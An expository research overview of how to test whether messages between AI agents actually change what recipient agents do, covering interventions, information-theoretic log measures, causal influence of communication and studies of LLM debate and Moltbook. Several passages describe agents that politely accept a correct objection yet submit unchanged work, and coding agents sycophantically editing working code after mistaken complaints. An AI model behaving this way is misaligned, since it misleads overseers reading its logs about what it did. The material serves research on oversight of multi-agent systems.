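# Testing whether messages between AI agents change what the recipients do

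## What it means for a message to make a difference

In a multi-agent AI system, several AI agents share a task and communicate while they work on it. Today the agents are mostly large language models, and their messages are ordinary text, such as answers, criticisms, plans and reports on finished work. Designers have the agents communicate in the hope that one will catch what another has missed. But a message can be true, well written and politely answered without changing what the recipient does. Researchers have developed tests to find out when that happens.

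Suppose a team has two agents, one that writes code and one that reviews it. The coding agent drafts a function that counts the days between two dates. The reviewer sends a message correctly pointing out that the function miscounts whenever the interval contains 29 February. The coding agent thanks the reviewer, agrees that leap years matter, and submits the draft unchanged.

The example is invented, but *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in failed discussions between language models, where agents may receive a correction and still not update their final answer. Teams of agents often do little better than a single agent on popular benchmarks, and *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) analysed the failures of seven widely used multi-agent frameworks to find out why.

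### Four kinds of system

The sender is the agent that produces a message, and the recipient is the agent that receives it. Systems differ a good deal in which agents fill these roles and in what counts as a message.

Some researchers start with neural networks that have no language, give them a channel for sending symbols, and reward them for success at a shared task. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) surveys this work. The symbols start out meaningless and can gain meaning only as the networks play. In a simple game, the sender sees two pictures, one of them marked, and sends a single symbol. The recipient sees the same pictures without the mark and must point to the one that was marked, so success depends on the message. When agents can also move around and act on their surroundings, they may do well without the channel, and whether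 they use it becomes an open question.

In peer debate, several language models answer the same question separately, read one another's answers and arguments, and answer again. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard procedure, in which each agent's prompt includes the other agents' responses and a request for an updated answer. This step repeats for a few rounds. The models converge on an answer or a vote settles it, with no referee.

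In a pipeline, agents work in sequence. A planner or coordinator sends a recommendation to an executor, which calls tools that change files, accounts or payments. A handoff is the point at which one agent's output becomes another's input. The coding team above is a small pipeline, and commercial platforms offer larger ones. Pitre and colleagues point to Amazon Bedrock, where a supervisor agent can coordinate specialised collaborators.

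Judged debate differs in structure from peer debate, though both are called debate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge who has seen the whole exchange then picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater can gain only if the other loses.

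This difference determines where an effect should appear. In peer debate every agent both sends and receives messages, and a persuasive argument shows up as a changed answer from one of the debaters. In judged debate the recipient that matters is the judge, and the debaters have reason to hold their positions. In an example that Irving and colleagues give about where to go on holiday, a debater that opens with Alaska and later switches to Hawaii ought to lose. Two debaters that never change their answers would therefore be worrying only in peer debate. A test of judged debate should check whether the verdict would have been different without their arguments.

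### Signalling and listening

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) divides communication into two parts. Positive signalling means the message is statistically related to what the sender observes or does. Positive listening means the recipient's behaviour depends on the message it receives.

Their formal definitions concern agents trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by reward. Let m̄ = (m₀, m₁, …, m_T) be the sequence of messages that an agent sends over an episode, ō the sequence of its observations and ā the sequence of its actions. The agent exhibits positive signalling if

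m̄ ⊥̸ ō  or  m̄ ⊥̸ ā,

where ⊥̸ stands for "is statistically dependent on". Someone who knows the messages can then make a better guess at what the agent saw or did than someone who does not. For listening, let π(o, m) be the recipient's policy, the rule by which it turns an observation o and an incoming message m into probabilities over actions. The recipient exhibits positive listening if there is some message m from another agent for which

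‖π(o, **0**) − π(o, m)‖_τ > 0.

Here **0** is a vector of zeros in place of the message, and ‖·‖_τ measures the distance between the courses of behaviour expected in the two cases.

The definition of signalling doesn't involve the recipient, so an agent can signal perfectly to a partner that ignores its messages. Lowe and colleagues found signalling that partners ignored among agents trained on simple matrix games. The reviewer in the opening case is also signalling if it tends to object about leap years when the code has a leap-year bug.

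Both definitions are very loose, as Lowe and colleagues acknowledge. Most agents that can communicate will satisfy them to some degree, so the useful thing to measure is the degree. The formula for listening also counts the messages an agent sends in return as part of its behaviour. Taken literally, it classes the coding agent as listening, because the agent would not have sent its thanks without the objection. A usable test has to specify in advance which behaviour counts, such as the submitted code, the final answer, the tool call or the verdict.

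### Observing and intervening

A correlation in the logs between a message and what its recipient does next is not enough to establish that the message made a difference. Suppose a company has records of a thousand reviews, in which coding agents rewrite their drafts far more often after an objection than after an approval. The objections may cause the rewrites. But hard tasks produce flawed drafts, which draw objections, and hard tasks may also lead a coding agent to go back over its work whatever the reviewer sends. Task difficulty would then explain both the objections and the rewrites, even if the objections had no effect. Another thousand records of the same kind would not resolve the ambiguity.

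In an intervention, the experimenter takes a recorded moment just before the coding agent reads the review and runs the agent from that point twice, once with the objection and once with something else in its place. The task, draft, instructions and tools are the same in both runs, so the difficulty of the task cannot explain a difference between them. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so two runs on identical input can also differ. The experimenter therefore repeats each version and compares how often each outcome occurs.

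Replacing or removing a message while everything else the recipient sees stays fixed is a message intervention. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, give a compact statement of it for language models that pass each other internal numerical states instead of text. They write the recipient's output as

y = R(ψ(c, M)),

where M is the message, c is the recipient's own context, ψ is the operation that combines the two, and R is the recipient. The intervention puts another message M̃ in the place of M and leaves the model, the prompt template and the method of generating output alone. Zhang and Emu also require that the message be the only path between the agents that changes, a condition that is easy to violate. If the reviewer had also written its objection as a comment in the code file, deleting the message would leave the objection in plain view, and the experimenter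 could wrongly conclude that it had no effect.

The same reasoning appears in earlier work on trained agents. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) rewarded agents for influencing others. Each agent estimated its influence by simulating alternative actions it could have taken and computing how the others' behaviour would have changed.

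Comparing a team with a single agent is a common but much weaker test. Zhu (2026), in *SwarmSafe-Delta*, points out that moving from one agent to several also changes the roles, the division of context, the number of model calls and sometimes the permissions, any of which could explain a different outcome. Zhu's alternative is to generate the upstream agents' work once, freeze it, and give the executor either the real message, no message, or a neutral placebo in the same format.

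### Four questions

What an intervention reveals depends on what the experimenter compares. Four questions need separate answers, and Zhang and Emu match each to its own comparison:

1. Does the message carry information? This requires comparing messages with what the sender saw or did, and the recipient plays no part in it.
2. Does the message's presence change the recipient? The comparison is between the recipient's behaviour with the message and with none.
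3. Does its particular content change the recipient? Here the original competes with another message of the same kind, for instance one written for a different task.
4. Does that change improve the result? The messages are the same pair as for content, but the experimenter now scores the outcomes.

In the opening case, the objection carries information, but it makes no difference if the coding agent would have submitted the same draft without a review. The log isn't enough to establish this, because it shows only that the submitted code matches the earlier draft. Without the review, the coding agent might have reread its work and found the bug, and the friendly exchange with the reviewer may have led it to stop checking too soon. The message would then have made the submitted code worse, even though the log shows no edits.

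Now suppose the coding agent does revise, renaming some variables and rewriting a loop, but the function still fails on 29 February. If a review of an unrelated sorting routine would have prompted the same changes, the agent revised because it received a message, regardless of what the message said. Such a message is decorative, meaning that its content could be replaced without changing what the recipient does. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) uses "decorative" in a similar sense for steps in a language model's written reasoning that contribute almost nothing to its answer.

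*Seq@K* (2026), which evaluates models that revise their work after feedback, contains a revision that might have been the same with different feedback. The feedback required a refusal to be based explicitly on the user's gender, but each new attempt reworded the refusal and still justified it by the user's netball team. The text shows that the revisions missed the point, but only replacing the feedback would establish whether another comment would have led to the same rewording. The word "content" also needs care when agents have learned their own code. Lazaridou and Baroni mention agents that inform each other through the number of turns they take before ending the game, whatever symbols they send. Swapping the symbols would have no effect, even though information does pass between the agents.

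In a third version, the coding agent acts on the objection. It adds a branch for leap years, which no other review would have led it to do, and the branch counts 29 February twice. The review's content has changed what the agent did, but the program is still wrong. *Self-Refining Topology Optimization via an LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) describes a good and a bad outcome in a team of agents that writes programs for engineering design. In one case, the reviewer traced a crash to a function that did not exist in the software library, the coding agent deleted the line, and the program ran. In another, the reviewer's correction introduced a new error and left the original problem unsolved. Working code is also at risk, since the coding agents in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) often edit it after a mistaken complaint from a user.

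A "no" to one of these questions does not settle the others. A reviewer that sends "please check again" after every draft conveys nothing about the draft, yet the request may lead the coding agent to look again and find the bug. Effects can also cancel. Suppose receiving any review distracts the coding agent enough to ruin five programs in a hundred, while correct objections lead it to fix five others. The team's success rate is then the same with or without reviews, even though their content matters.

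### Why builders and overseers need the answer

Each pattern of answers calls for a different fix to the system. If correct objections don't change what the coding agent does, the team should improve how the agent handles its input rather than improve the reviewer. If any review works as well as the right one, a fixed instruction to check again would use less compute. If the agent follows objections into new errors, the team needs a check on the reviewer's advice, perhaps a test run before submission. The overall success rate does not distinguish these cases. Pitre and colleagues make the same point about debates, where a wrong final answer does not show whether the fault lay in the initial reasoning, the influence of peers, a failed recovery or the way the system combined the answers.

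A cautious builder can't simply remove the messages, either. Zhu observes that a bad recommendation may lead an executor that already has the information it needs into an avoidable risk, while another executor may depend on an upstream agent for the one piece of information that makes safe action possible.

Reading transcripts for signs of neglect helps up to a point. Pitre and colleagues include ignored corrections among their failure types, and *CooperBench* (2026), a test of coding agents that work in pairs, has categories for direct questions that get no reply, are ignored or receive a vague answer. Missing replies are fairly easy to spot this way, but neglect is harder to detect when the recipient replies promptly and agrees, as the coding agent in the opening case did.

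That is a particular difficulty for people who oversee agents by reading their messages to each other. Lowe and colleagues give human monitoring as one reason to measure communication properly, because people want to understand why agents make the decisions they do. A supervisor who reads the log of the opening case finds a correct objection and a grateful reply, and may reasonably conclude that the review worked. Comparing the submitted file with the draft would correct that mistake, but often no such simple comparison is available. When an executor approves a payment after a long explanation from a coordinator, the log alone cannot show whether the executor would have approved it anyway.

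## Measuring communication from logs, and how it misleads

Rerunning an agent with a different message costs money and requires access to the agent, its prompt and its tools. Researchers have therefore often judged communication from existing logs alone, at first among agents that learn their own signals and now among language models. When Lowe and colleagues reviewed the measures in use, they found that most concerned positive signalling and only one explicitly aimed at positive listening. A later review, *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), covered 181 publications and still gave incorrect use of established metrics as a reason for writing a taxonomy.

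### What the common measures compute

Speaker consistency measures how much an agent's message reveals about that same agent's next action. It is the mutual information between the two:

SC = Σₐ Σₘ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ].

Here p(a, m) is the share of recorded episodes in which the agent sent message m and then took action a, while p(a) and p(m) are the shares with that action and with that message. If the message doesn't help predict the action, p(a, m) equals p(a)p(m), so every logarithm is zero and the score is zero. If an agent goes left and right equally often, and always sends X before going left and Y before going right, each of these two pairs has probability 1/2, compared with 1/4 if messages and actions were independent. The score is then log 2, about 0.69 with natural logarithms, which is the maximum for two actions.

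Speaker consistency can only measure signalling, because its formula does not include the recipient. It also misses some signalling. An agent that reports what it saw or did earlier may score zero, and an agent that always takes the same action will score zero whatever it sends.

Context independence concerns the link between messages and concepts, such as the colours of objects. For each concept c, the analyst finds the message mᶜ that most strongly indicates it, and then averages over the set of concepts C:

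CI = (1/|C|) Σ_c p(mᶜ | c) · p(c | mᶜ).

An agent scores 1 if it reserves one symbol for each concept and always uses it. If it uses two symbols for red equally often, it loses half the score for red, although either symbol identifies the colour. The analyst also needs a list of concepts, which is easy to write for coloured blocks and much harder for code reviews. Like speaker consistency, the measure leaves out the recipient.

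Some researchers report the entropy of an agent's messages, −Σₘ p(m) log p(m), which is low when the agent keeps sending the same message. Low entropy for a given input may reflect a stable vocabulary, but an agent that sends one symbol in every situation also has the lowest possible entropy, and its messages convey nothing. Lowe and colleagues conclude that entropy measures neither signalling nor listening.

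Instantaneous coordination, which Jaques and colleagues used, has the same formula as speaker consistency, except that a is now the recipient's action. Because it averages over all situations, it can be zero when the recipient listens but responds differently in different contexts. It can also be high when the recipient doesn't listen. For example, if two agents can both see a traffic light, one might send "red" whenever the light is red while the other brakes because it sees the light. The message and the braking would then always coincide. Lowe and colleagues class a positive score as sufficient evidence of listening, but that is safe only if nothing that both agents can see drives the message and the action. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) still uses this measure, the mutual information between a message and the recipient's action, to estimate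 the message's behavioural impact.

Counting pairs of messages and actions doesn't work when the messages are paragraphs of text and no two are alike. An analyst can train a classifier to predict the recipient's action from the message, and test it on conversations held back from training. Accuracy above chance doesn't show that the message influenced the action, because both may depend on the same context, as in the traffic-light objection. A better design compares a classifier that has only the recipient's context with one that has the context and the message. If the message adds no accuracy, either the recipient ignores it or it duplicates the context. If it adds accuracy, something missing from the logs may still have caused both the message and the action.

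Classifiers can also measure what a message reveals about its sender. Zhang and Emu test whether a message reveals that the sender's own answer is correct, and compare the result with a reference computed on shuffled data. A positive result shows only that the message carries this information. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) also measures only what a message contains. It estimates the mutual information between a long text and one model's summary of it, in pipelines where a second model answers from the summary. A summary can retain a great deal that the second model never uses.

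The oldest test is whether agents earn more reward when they have a channel. In a game where the recipient can only find the right picture by using the message, success is a fair measure of communication. Where agents also act on their surroundings, a gain shows that the channel helps but not how. Even a random symbol can help if both agents see it and use it like a coin toss to coordinate their choices. When agents trained with one method earn more than agents trained with another, the cause may be better actions rather than better messages. And if agents without a channel can earn the same reward through a learned convention, the test will show no gain, even if agents with a channel do communicate. Lowe and colleagues recommend training separate agents from scratch with and without the channel. A network that has always received messages may fail when they are blanked out, even if they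 never contained anything useful.

### Consistent speakers with no audience

To test these scores, Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on matrix games. In each round, both agents see a table of the rewards each will get for every combination of their actions. One agent sends a symbol, the other sends one back, and then both act simultaneously. There is no penalty for sending symbols, and the agents' interests only partly overlap. The games had two, four or eight actions per agent, with four, six or ten symbols respectively.

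When the payoffs stayed the same in every round, no signalling developed, because each agent could adapt to what the other usually did. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, speaker consistency was 0.000. The researchers then drew new payoffs at random for every round, which made a partner's action harder to predict and gave the agents a reason to announce their intentions.

The agents appeared to communicate. In the smallest test games, their speaker consistency was 0.187, compared with 0.001 for agents sending random symbols. Their context independence was also higher (0.408 against 0.137), and their message entropy was lower (1.116 against 1.386). The learned policies also suggested communication, with one agent clearly signalling its next action.

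Next, the researchers scrambled the messages throughout training. Each agent still chose a symbol, but its partner received a random one, so nothing an agent sent could affect anyone. They computed speaker consistency from the symbols the agents had chosen, at the end of training:

| Training condition | 2×2 games | 4×4 games | 8×8 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages delivered normally | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
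| Messages scrambled before delivery | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for actions and messages | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Scrambling made no detectable difference to the scores or the rewards. In the smallest games, the average reward was 1.43 with normal delivery and 1.42 with scrambling. An analyst who had only the sent messages and the actions could not have told whether delivery was normal or scrambled.

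The correlation arose because each agent was a single neural network whose last shared layer fed two outputs, one for the action and one for the message. To act well, the network must represent games in that layer so that a straight boundary separates games that call for different actions. The message output also divides the layer with straight boundaries. Even if its weights are random, these boundaries are likely to separate the games partly by action, so certain symbols end up accompanying certain actions.

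The last two rows of the table fit this account. An output that had never learned to send messages still produced high scores, and giving messages a separate network removed most of the correlation. Lowe and colleagues say the correlation disappeared completely, but about a quarter of it remained in the 4×4 games. They found the same pattern when they gave the agents a memory of the previous five rounds and a different learning algorithm.

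Agents with a working channel ignored symbols that did reveal their partner's next action. To find out why, the researchers trained classifiers, or probes, to predict the partner's action from the payoffs, with and without the partner's message. Leaving out the message did not significantly reduce the probes' accuracy. The agents could already see the payoffs, so the messages were redundant. A message can therefore carry information when considered alone but add nothing to what its recipient already has.

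Inspecting the networks' weights would not have exposed the problem. An agent cannot respond to messages if all its weights on them are zero, but in these experiments those weights were about as large as the weights on the payoffs.

Lowe and colleagues suggest this failure could occur wherever messages and actions share learned features, which is a common design, though they do not claim it is frequent. Language-model agents have this design too, since the same model, reading the same context, usually writes a plan to other agents and then carries it out. Its messages would predict its actions even if no other agent read them.

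### Agreement, convergence and replies

Language model agents can end up agreeing, converge in their wording, reply to one another, and credit each other's arguments for reasons other than influence. Seeing these patterns in a transcript therefore doesn't by itself show that the agents influenced each other.

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Convinced Whom?* that when three models finish a debate with the same answer, their agreement may be three separate pieces of evidence or one model's decision copied by the other two. The models might also have agreed without the exchange, because models can change their answers just by reconsidering them. Batra and colleagues therefore compare debate with a no-peer control, in which the same models answer the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's responses.

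An explicit acknowledgement, such as "agent 2's argument has persuaded me", doesn't reliably show which argument changed an agent's answer. Batra and colleagues found that answers were often settled before the model wrote any reasons. They had models choose an answer immediately after reading the latest round of messages. Among responses in which Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer during debate, this early choice matched the eventual answer 65.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% for changes in the no-peer control. The gap was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, at 52.4% against 35.4%. So peers did have an effect, but much of the reasoning in the transcript came after it. For the same reason, a peer may have influenced an agent that never mentions it.

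In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) details how rapid convergence misled him. In his naming game, 24 agents meet in random pairs, and each proposes one of ten names. A population has reached a convention once at least 95% of its last 50 meetings produce a match. Populations built from six of the models reached one after 50 meetings, the earliest the rule allows. In the five cases with full records, every one of the first twenty meetings was already a match, always on the first name in the list. Agents that agree from their first meeting cannot have negotiated, so Bin Tareaf initially concluded that the models were retrieving a convention rather than forming one.

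All the agents, however, had seen the same names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own random ordering, the five populations still settled on a shared name, but took between 75 and 129 meetings. Another model converged in only two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long as before. Part of the agreement came from the models' shared preference for certain names, but they also negotiated when they no longer had a common list order to rely on. No one could have told these explanations apart using the original logs, because the list order never varied.

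Imitation raises the same difficulty in conversations between two models, because a model may drift towards a certain style whoever it talks to. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) therefore compares how a model behaves with a given partner to how it behaves with a copy of itself, and counts only the difference as the partner's influence. By this measure, Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners' use of bold type, among other habits. The comparison covers whole conversations, so it cannot show which messages caused the change.

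### Two readings of Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote, has given researchers far larger logs. Two studies from February 2026 used these logs and reached opposite conclusions about whether agents respond to one another.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents for a month and concluded that the agents respond strongly to social rewards. For each agent, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its most upvoted one. This share averaged about 60% among the most popular agents and fell to about 35% among less popular ones. But agents collect upvotes by posting, so those that kept posting after a success would also become more popular. The researchers did not compare this share with the share that follows an ordinary post.

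Feng and colleagues also found that 71% of agents stuck less closely to their stated personas after their most popular post, which they interpreted as an effect of the reward. But in their data, persona similarity fell steadily over agents' first week anyway. On 9 February, 96% of the day's posts were for a token-trading scheme, and a surge like that could pull many agents' posts away from their personas regardless of votes.

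Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, built baselines for such trends. They took the posts an agent wrote before and after commenting on someone else's post (for example, 20 on each side) and measured whether the later ones were closer in meaning to that post. They then repeated the calculation with a random post from the same day that the agent had not commented on. The average change was about zero, and the distributions for the commented-on and random posts largely overlapped. For votes, they tested whether agents moved towards the topics of their highest-scoring posts, then repeated the test with the scores shuffled among the posts. The results were almost the same. They call this pattern "interaction without influence".

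Li and colleagues' baselines account for daily news and gradual drift much better than a plain before-and-after comparison, but their conclusion is broader than what they measured. They examined the topics and wording of later posts, so an agent could have changed its mind within a comment thread, or acted differently elsewhere, without affecting the score. An average of zero could also mean that some agents moved towards what they read and others moved away.

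Changes made by the platform can also be mistaken for influence between agents. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that posting volume, comment rates and upvote rates on Moltbook shifted, sometimes overnight, when the instructions given to agents changed. Thousands of agents that change their habits on the same day may seem to be copying one another when they have only received the same new instructions.

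### Information measures for groups of language models

More elaborate statistics can remove some of these alternative explanations. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, propose semantic transfer entropy, which measures how much one speaker's earlier words help to predict what another will say next. For a source Y and a target X,

STE(Y→X) = E[ log p(X | X⁻, Y⁻, Z⁻) − log p(X | X⁻, Z⁻) ],

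where X⁻ and Y⁻ are the two speakers' earlier contributions, Z⁻ is everyone else's, and E is an average over the conversation. A separate language model supplies the probabilities. It scores the target's actual words twice, the second time with its access to the source's words blocked. This resembles a message intervention, but the blocking affects only the model doing the scoring. The target has already spoken, and nobody learns what it would have said without the message.

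The formula includes the target's own history and the rest of the conversation, so a speaker who repeats its habits or follows a third party does not inflate the score. One experiment suggests that the score still does not measure listening. Goodall and colleagues used GPT-5-nano to generate 3,000 conversations between speakers instructed to be flexible or rigid, with rigidity defined as difficulty in changing one's thinking when faced with new information. If the score tracked receptiveness, it should have been lower when the target was rigid, but the target's style made no difference (p = 0.920). In these conversations the score depended on the source's style, with flexible sources scoring 0.52 and rigid ones 0.46. However, the speakers instructed to be rigid may have been no less responsive, since the study did not test that independently.

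The same study's analysis of people asking others to donate to charity shows a similar gap between predicting words and changing minds. The score was lower when persuaders told personal stories, but Goodall and colleagues caution that this does not mean the stories were unpersuasive. They add that a causal reading would require a conversation whose statistical properties stay constant, a language model that captures the relevant dependencies, and no hidden factor influencing both speakers. Two agents with the same system prompt would violate the last condition.

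Other work looks for structure in a whole group. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of ten agents each propose a number, with the aim of making the total match a hidden target. The only feedback was whether the total was too high or too low. Riedl then asked how well the current guesses of two agents, Xᵢ and Xⱼ, predict the pair's next guesses T, and split the predictive information into four parts:

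I({Xᵢ, Xⱼ}; T) = Uᵢ + Uⱼ + Red + Syn.

Uᵢ and Uⱼ are what each agent's guess contributes alone, Red (redundancy) is what both guesses supply equally, and Syn (synergy) is what is available only from the two together. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends this kind of analysis for testing the common claim that a team of agents is more than the sum of its parts.

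Riedl compared the scores with those from two kinds of shuffled data. The first breaks the link between each agent and its own sequence of guesses, which tests whether the pattern depends on agents keeping distinct roles. The second shifts the agents' sequences in time relative to one another. This preserves each agent's rhythm but destroys the alignment between agents, so a score higher than those from this shuffled data cannot come from ten agents oscillating independently. Synergy was above its baseline in all three versions of the experiment, which differed in the agents' prompts.

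But these agents could not send messages. They did not see one another's guesses or know how many others there were, and only the shared feedback connected them. So positive synergy is not evidence of communication, even after both controls, and Riedl claims no causal direction beyond the order of events in time. Riedl did assign prompts to groups at random, so the study supports the causal claim that telling agents to think about what others might do changed how the groups coordinated. The evidence linking coordination to performance is weaker. Groups did better when synergy and redundancy were both high, but that result comes from a regression across groups, and overall success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts.

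### When logs are enough, or all there is

Log measures are easy to compute, and they can help an experimenter decide where to run more demanding tests. Low message entropy, for example, quickly reveals a reviewer that sends "please check again" after every draft. In a system with hundreds of handoffs, an experimenter can use a classifier to find those where the message predicts the recipient's action better than the context does, and test these first. Handoffs with low scores may still be worth testing, because several of the measures can miss messages that do affect what the recipient does.

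Any such screening needs a shuffled baseline, because small samples inflate estimates of mutual information. Even the agents that sent random symbols in Lowe and colleagues' games scored slightly above zero, from 0.001 in the smallest games to 0.016 in the largest. Reading the logs can also suggest which experiment to run. Bin Tareaf added the shuffled name lists only after an audit of transcripts revealed the other explanation.

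Sometimes nobody can rerun the system. Outside researchers cannot replay a month of Moltbook, and the model involved in a past failure may no longer be available. The analysis then has to rely on comparisons. The better ones account for what the recipient could already see and compare each case that has a message with a similar case that doesn't, as Li and colleagues did with posts from the same day. An outage can also help if it drops some messages for reasons unrelated to their content or the difficulty of the task, because comparing the agents that missed them with the agents that received them is then close to an experiment.

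## Computing the causal influence of a message

An experimenter who can run the recipient can change its messages directly instead of waiting for an outage to drop them. The causal influence of communication (CIC) measures how much the recipient's distribution over actions changes when only the message changes. Lowe and colleagues proposed it as a direct measure of positive listening. They took the name from Jaques and colleagues, who developed a variant at about the same time.

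The recipient's policy assigns a probability to each action for any input, so the experimenter can look up what the recipient would do after messages that nobody sent. The one-step version considers only the recipient's next action:

1. Fix one game i, including the payoffs and everything each agent observes.
2. List every message m that the sender could send, with the probability pᵢ(m) that it would send it in this game.
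3. Give the recipient each message in turn, change nothing else, and record its probability pᵢ(a | m) of taking each action a.
4. Multiply the two to get pᵢ(a, m) = pᵢ(a | m) pᵢ(m), and add up over the messages to get pᵢ(a), the recipient's average behaviour in this game.
5. Compute the mutual information between message and action within the game, then average over all T games.

As a formula,

CIC = (1/T) Σᵢ Σₐ Σₘ pᵢ(a, m) log [ pᵢ(a, m) / (pᵢ(a) pᵢ(m)) ].

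These probabilities come from the recipient's policy in a single game, unlike those used in instantaneous coordination. The payoffs are fixed within a game, so they can't produce a correlation by affecting both agents. If the recipient ignores the message, pᵢ(a | m) is the same for every m and the score is zero.

### Copying and opposing

Suppose a sender can send L or R, and a recipient can go left or right. In half the games the recipient should copy the message, and in the other half it should do the opposite. It plays perfectly, and the sender sends L and R equally often in both kinds of game. The message and action then occur together with these probabilities:

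| Message and action | Copy games | Oppose games | All games pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, left | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| L, right | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| R, left | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| R, right | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |

Each message and each action has probability 1/2 in every column. Instantaneous coordination uses the pooled column:

4 × 1/4 × ln [ (1/4) / (1/2 × 1/2) ] = ln 1 = 0.

CIC uses the first two columns separately. In a copy game, only two pairs ever occur, so the score is

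2 × 1/2 × ln [ (1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2) ] = ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

An oppose game gives the same result, so the average is also ln 2, the highest possible score for two actions. The recipient follows the message in every game, but pooling the games completely hides this influence.

Lowe and colleagues give a similar example, in which one agent truthfully announces its action and the other's best reply depends on randomly drawn payoffs. The example also shows a weakness in CIC. A truthful sender with one best action always sends the same message in a given game, so that message has probability 1 and the formula gives zero, even if the recipient would have reacted to a different message. Giving all messages equal weight avoids this, but the score then also reflects reactions to messages the sender would never send.

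### A minimum that should be zero

Lowe and colleagues computed CIC for the agents they had trained on random payoffs, using 1,000 test games and five training runs. The excess in this table is the average minus the minimum:

| Games | Messages available | Minimum CIC | Average CIC | Excess | Games within 2% of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 4 | 1.386 | 1.408 | 0.022 | 89.3% |
| 4×4 | 6 | 1.792 | 1.797 | 0.005 | 97.9% |
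| 8×8 | 10 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 0.000 | 99.9% |

The paper describes the minimum as the value when changing the message has no effect on the recipient's actions. The printed formula and algorithm give zero in that case, but the reported minimums are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of available messages. Neither the main text nor the appendices explain the discrepancy. Mistakenly weighting all messages equally and then dividing by pᵢ(m) once too often would produce exactly these figures, but the paper doesn't contain enough detail to confirm that this happened.

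If the same constant was added to every game's score, the excess is the true influence. It is about 3% of the maximum, ln 2, in the 2×2 games and even smaller in the larger games. The last column is less reliable because its 2% margin grows with the minimum, from 0.028 in the 2×2 games to 0.046 in the 8×8 games. Still, the averages suggest that messages had little effect on the recipients, which agrees with the scrambled-message results. Anyone who reuses the measure can catch this kind of error by first scoring a recipient that cannot see the messages, which should get zero.

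### Training agents to influence and to listen

When agents start out sending random symbols, they have no reason to listen to each other, and therefore no reason to send anything useful. Some researchers have tried to solve this problem by adding a term for influence to the training objective.

Jaques and colleagues gave the sender the reward r = αe + βc, where e is the reward from the game, c is the sender's influence, and α and β set their weights. For a sender k that sends message mₖ,

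c = Σⱼ D_KL[ p(aⱼ | mₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ].

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The first distribution is for recipient j's next action aⱼ, given the message and what j observes, sⱼ. The second is j's action distribution averaged over the messages k might have sent. The average of each term over those messages equals the mutual information between message and action in that situation, which is the quantity inside CIC. The training reward uses the value for the message actually sent, so that the sender can learn which messages had an effect.

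In these experiments, Jaques and colleagues gave the influence reward only to the part of each network that chose messages. The part that chose actions learned from the game's reward alone, so recipients had no incentive to follow useless messages. The agents played two games in groups of five. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents clean a river, and in Harvest, apples stop growing back if agents pick them too quickly. The influence-trained agents reached a final collective reward of 166 in Cleanup and 951 in Harvest, compared with 89 and 485 for standard agents without a channel. For most of training, they also did better than agents that had a channel but no influence reward. The best setting in Cleanup had α = 0, which means the senders learned what to send from influence alone.

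Jaques and colleagues also compared 100 combinations of training settings and random seeds. The more messages influenced an agent, the more reward it tended to earn, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the messages carried useful information. But settings that help agents learn in general could have raised both influence and reward.

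Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied the pressure to the recipient instead. They added this term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

L = −Σₐ |π(a | x) − π̄(a | x′)|.

Here x is the recipient's history of observations, actions and messages, and x′ is the same history without the messages. The loss falls as the recipient's policies with and without messages become more different, so the recipient learns to act differently because of the messages. To estimate the message-free policy π̄, Eccles and colleagues fed the recipient's network zeros in place of messages and trained it to predict the recipient's usual behaviour from its past observations and actions. A separate loss encouraged the sender to use many symbols overall but to choose more predictably among them in any one situation.

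They tested these objectives on two tasks. In the first, the sender sees a handwritten digit and sends one of 20 symbols, and the recipient must add that digit to another that only it can see. In the second, Treasure Hunt, one agent can find the treasure but not reach it, while its partner can reach it but sees little of the map. The table shows how many of 50 runs counted as successful, meaning that they earned more than agents could without communicating:

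| Added objective | Adding digits | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Listening | 88% | 64% |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

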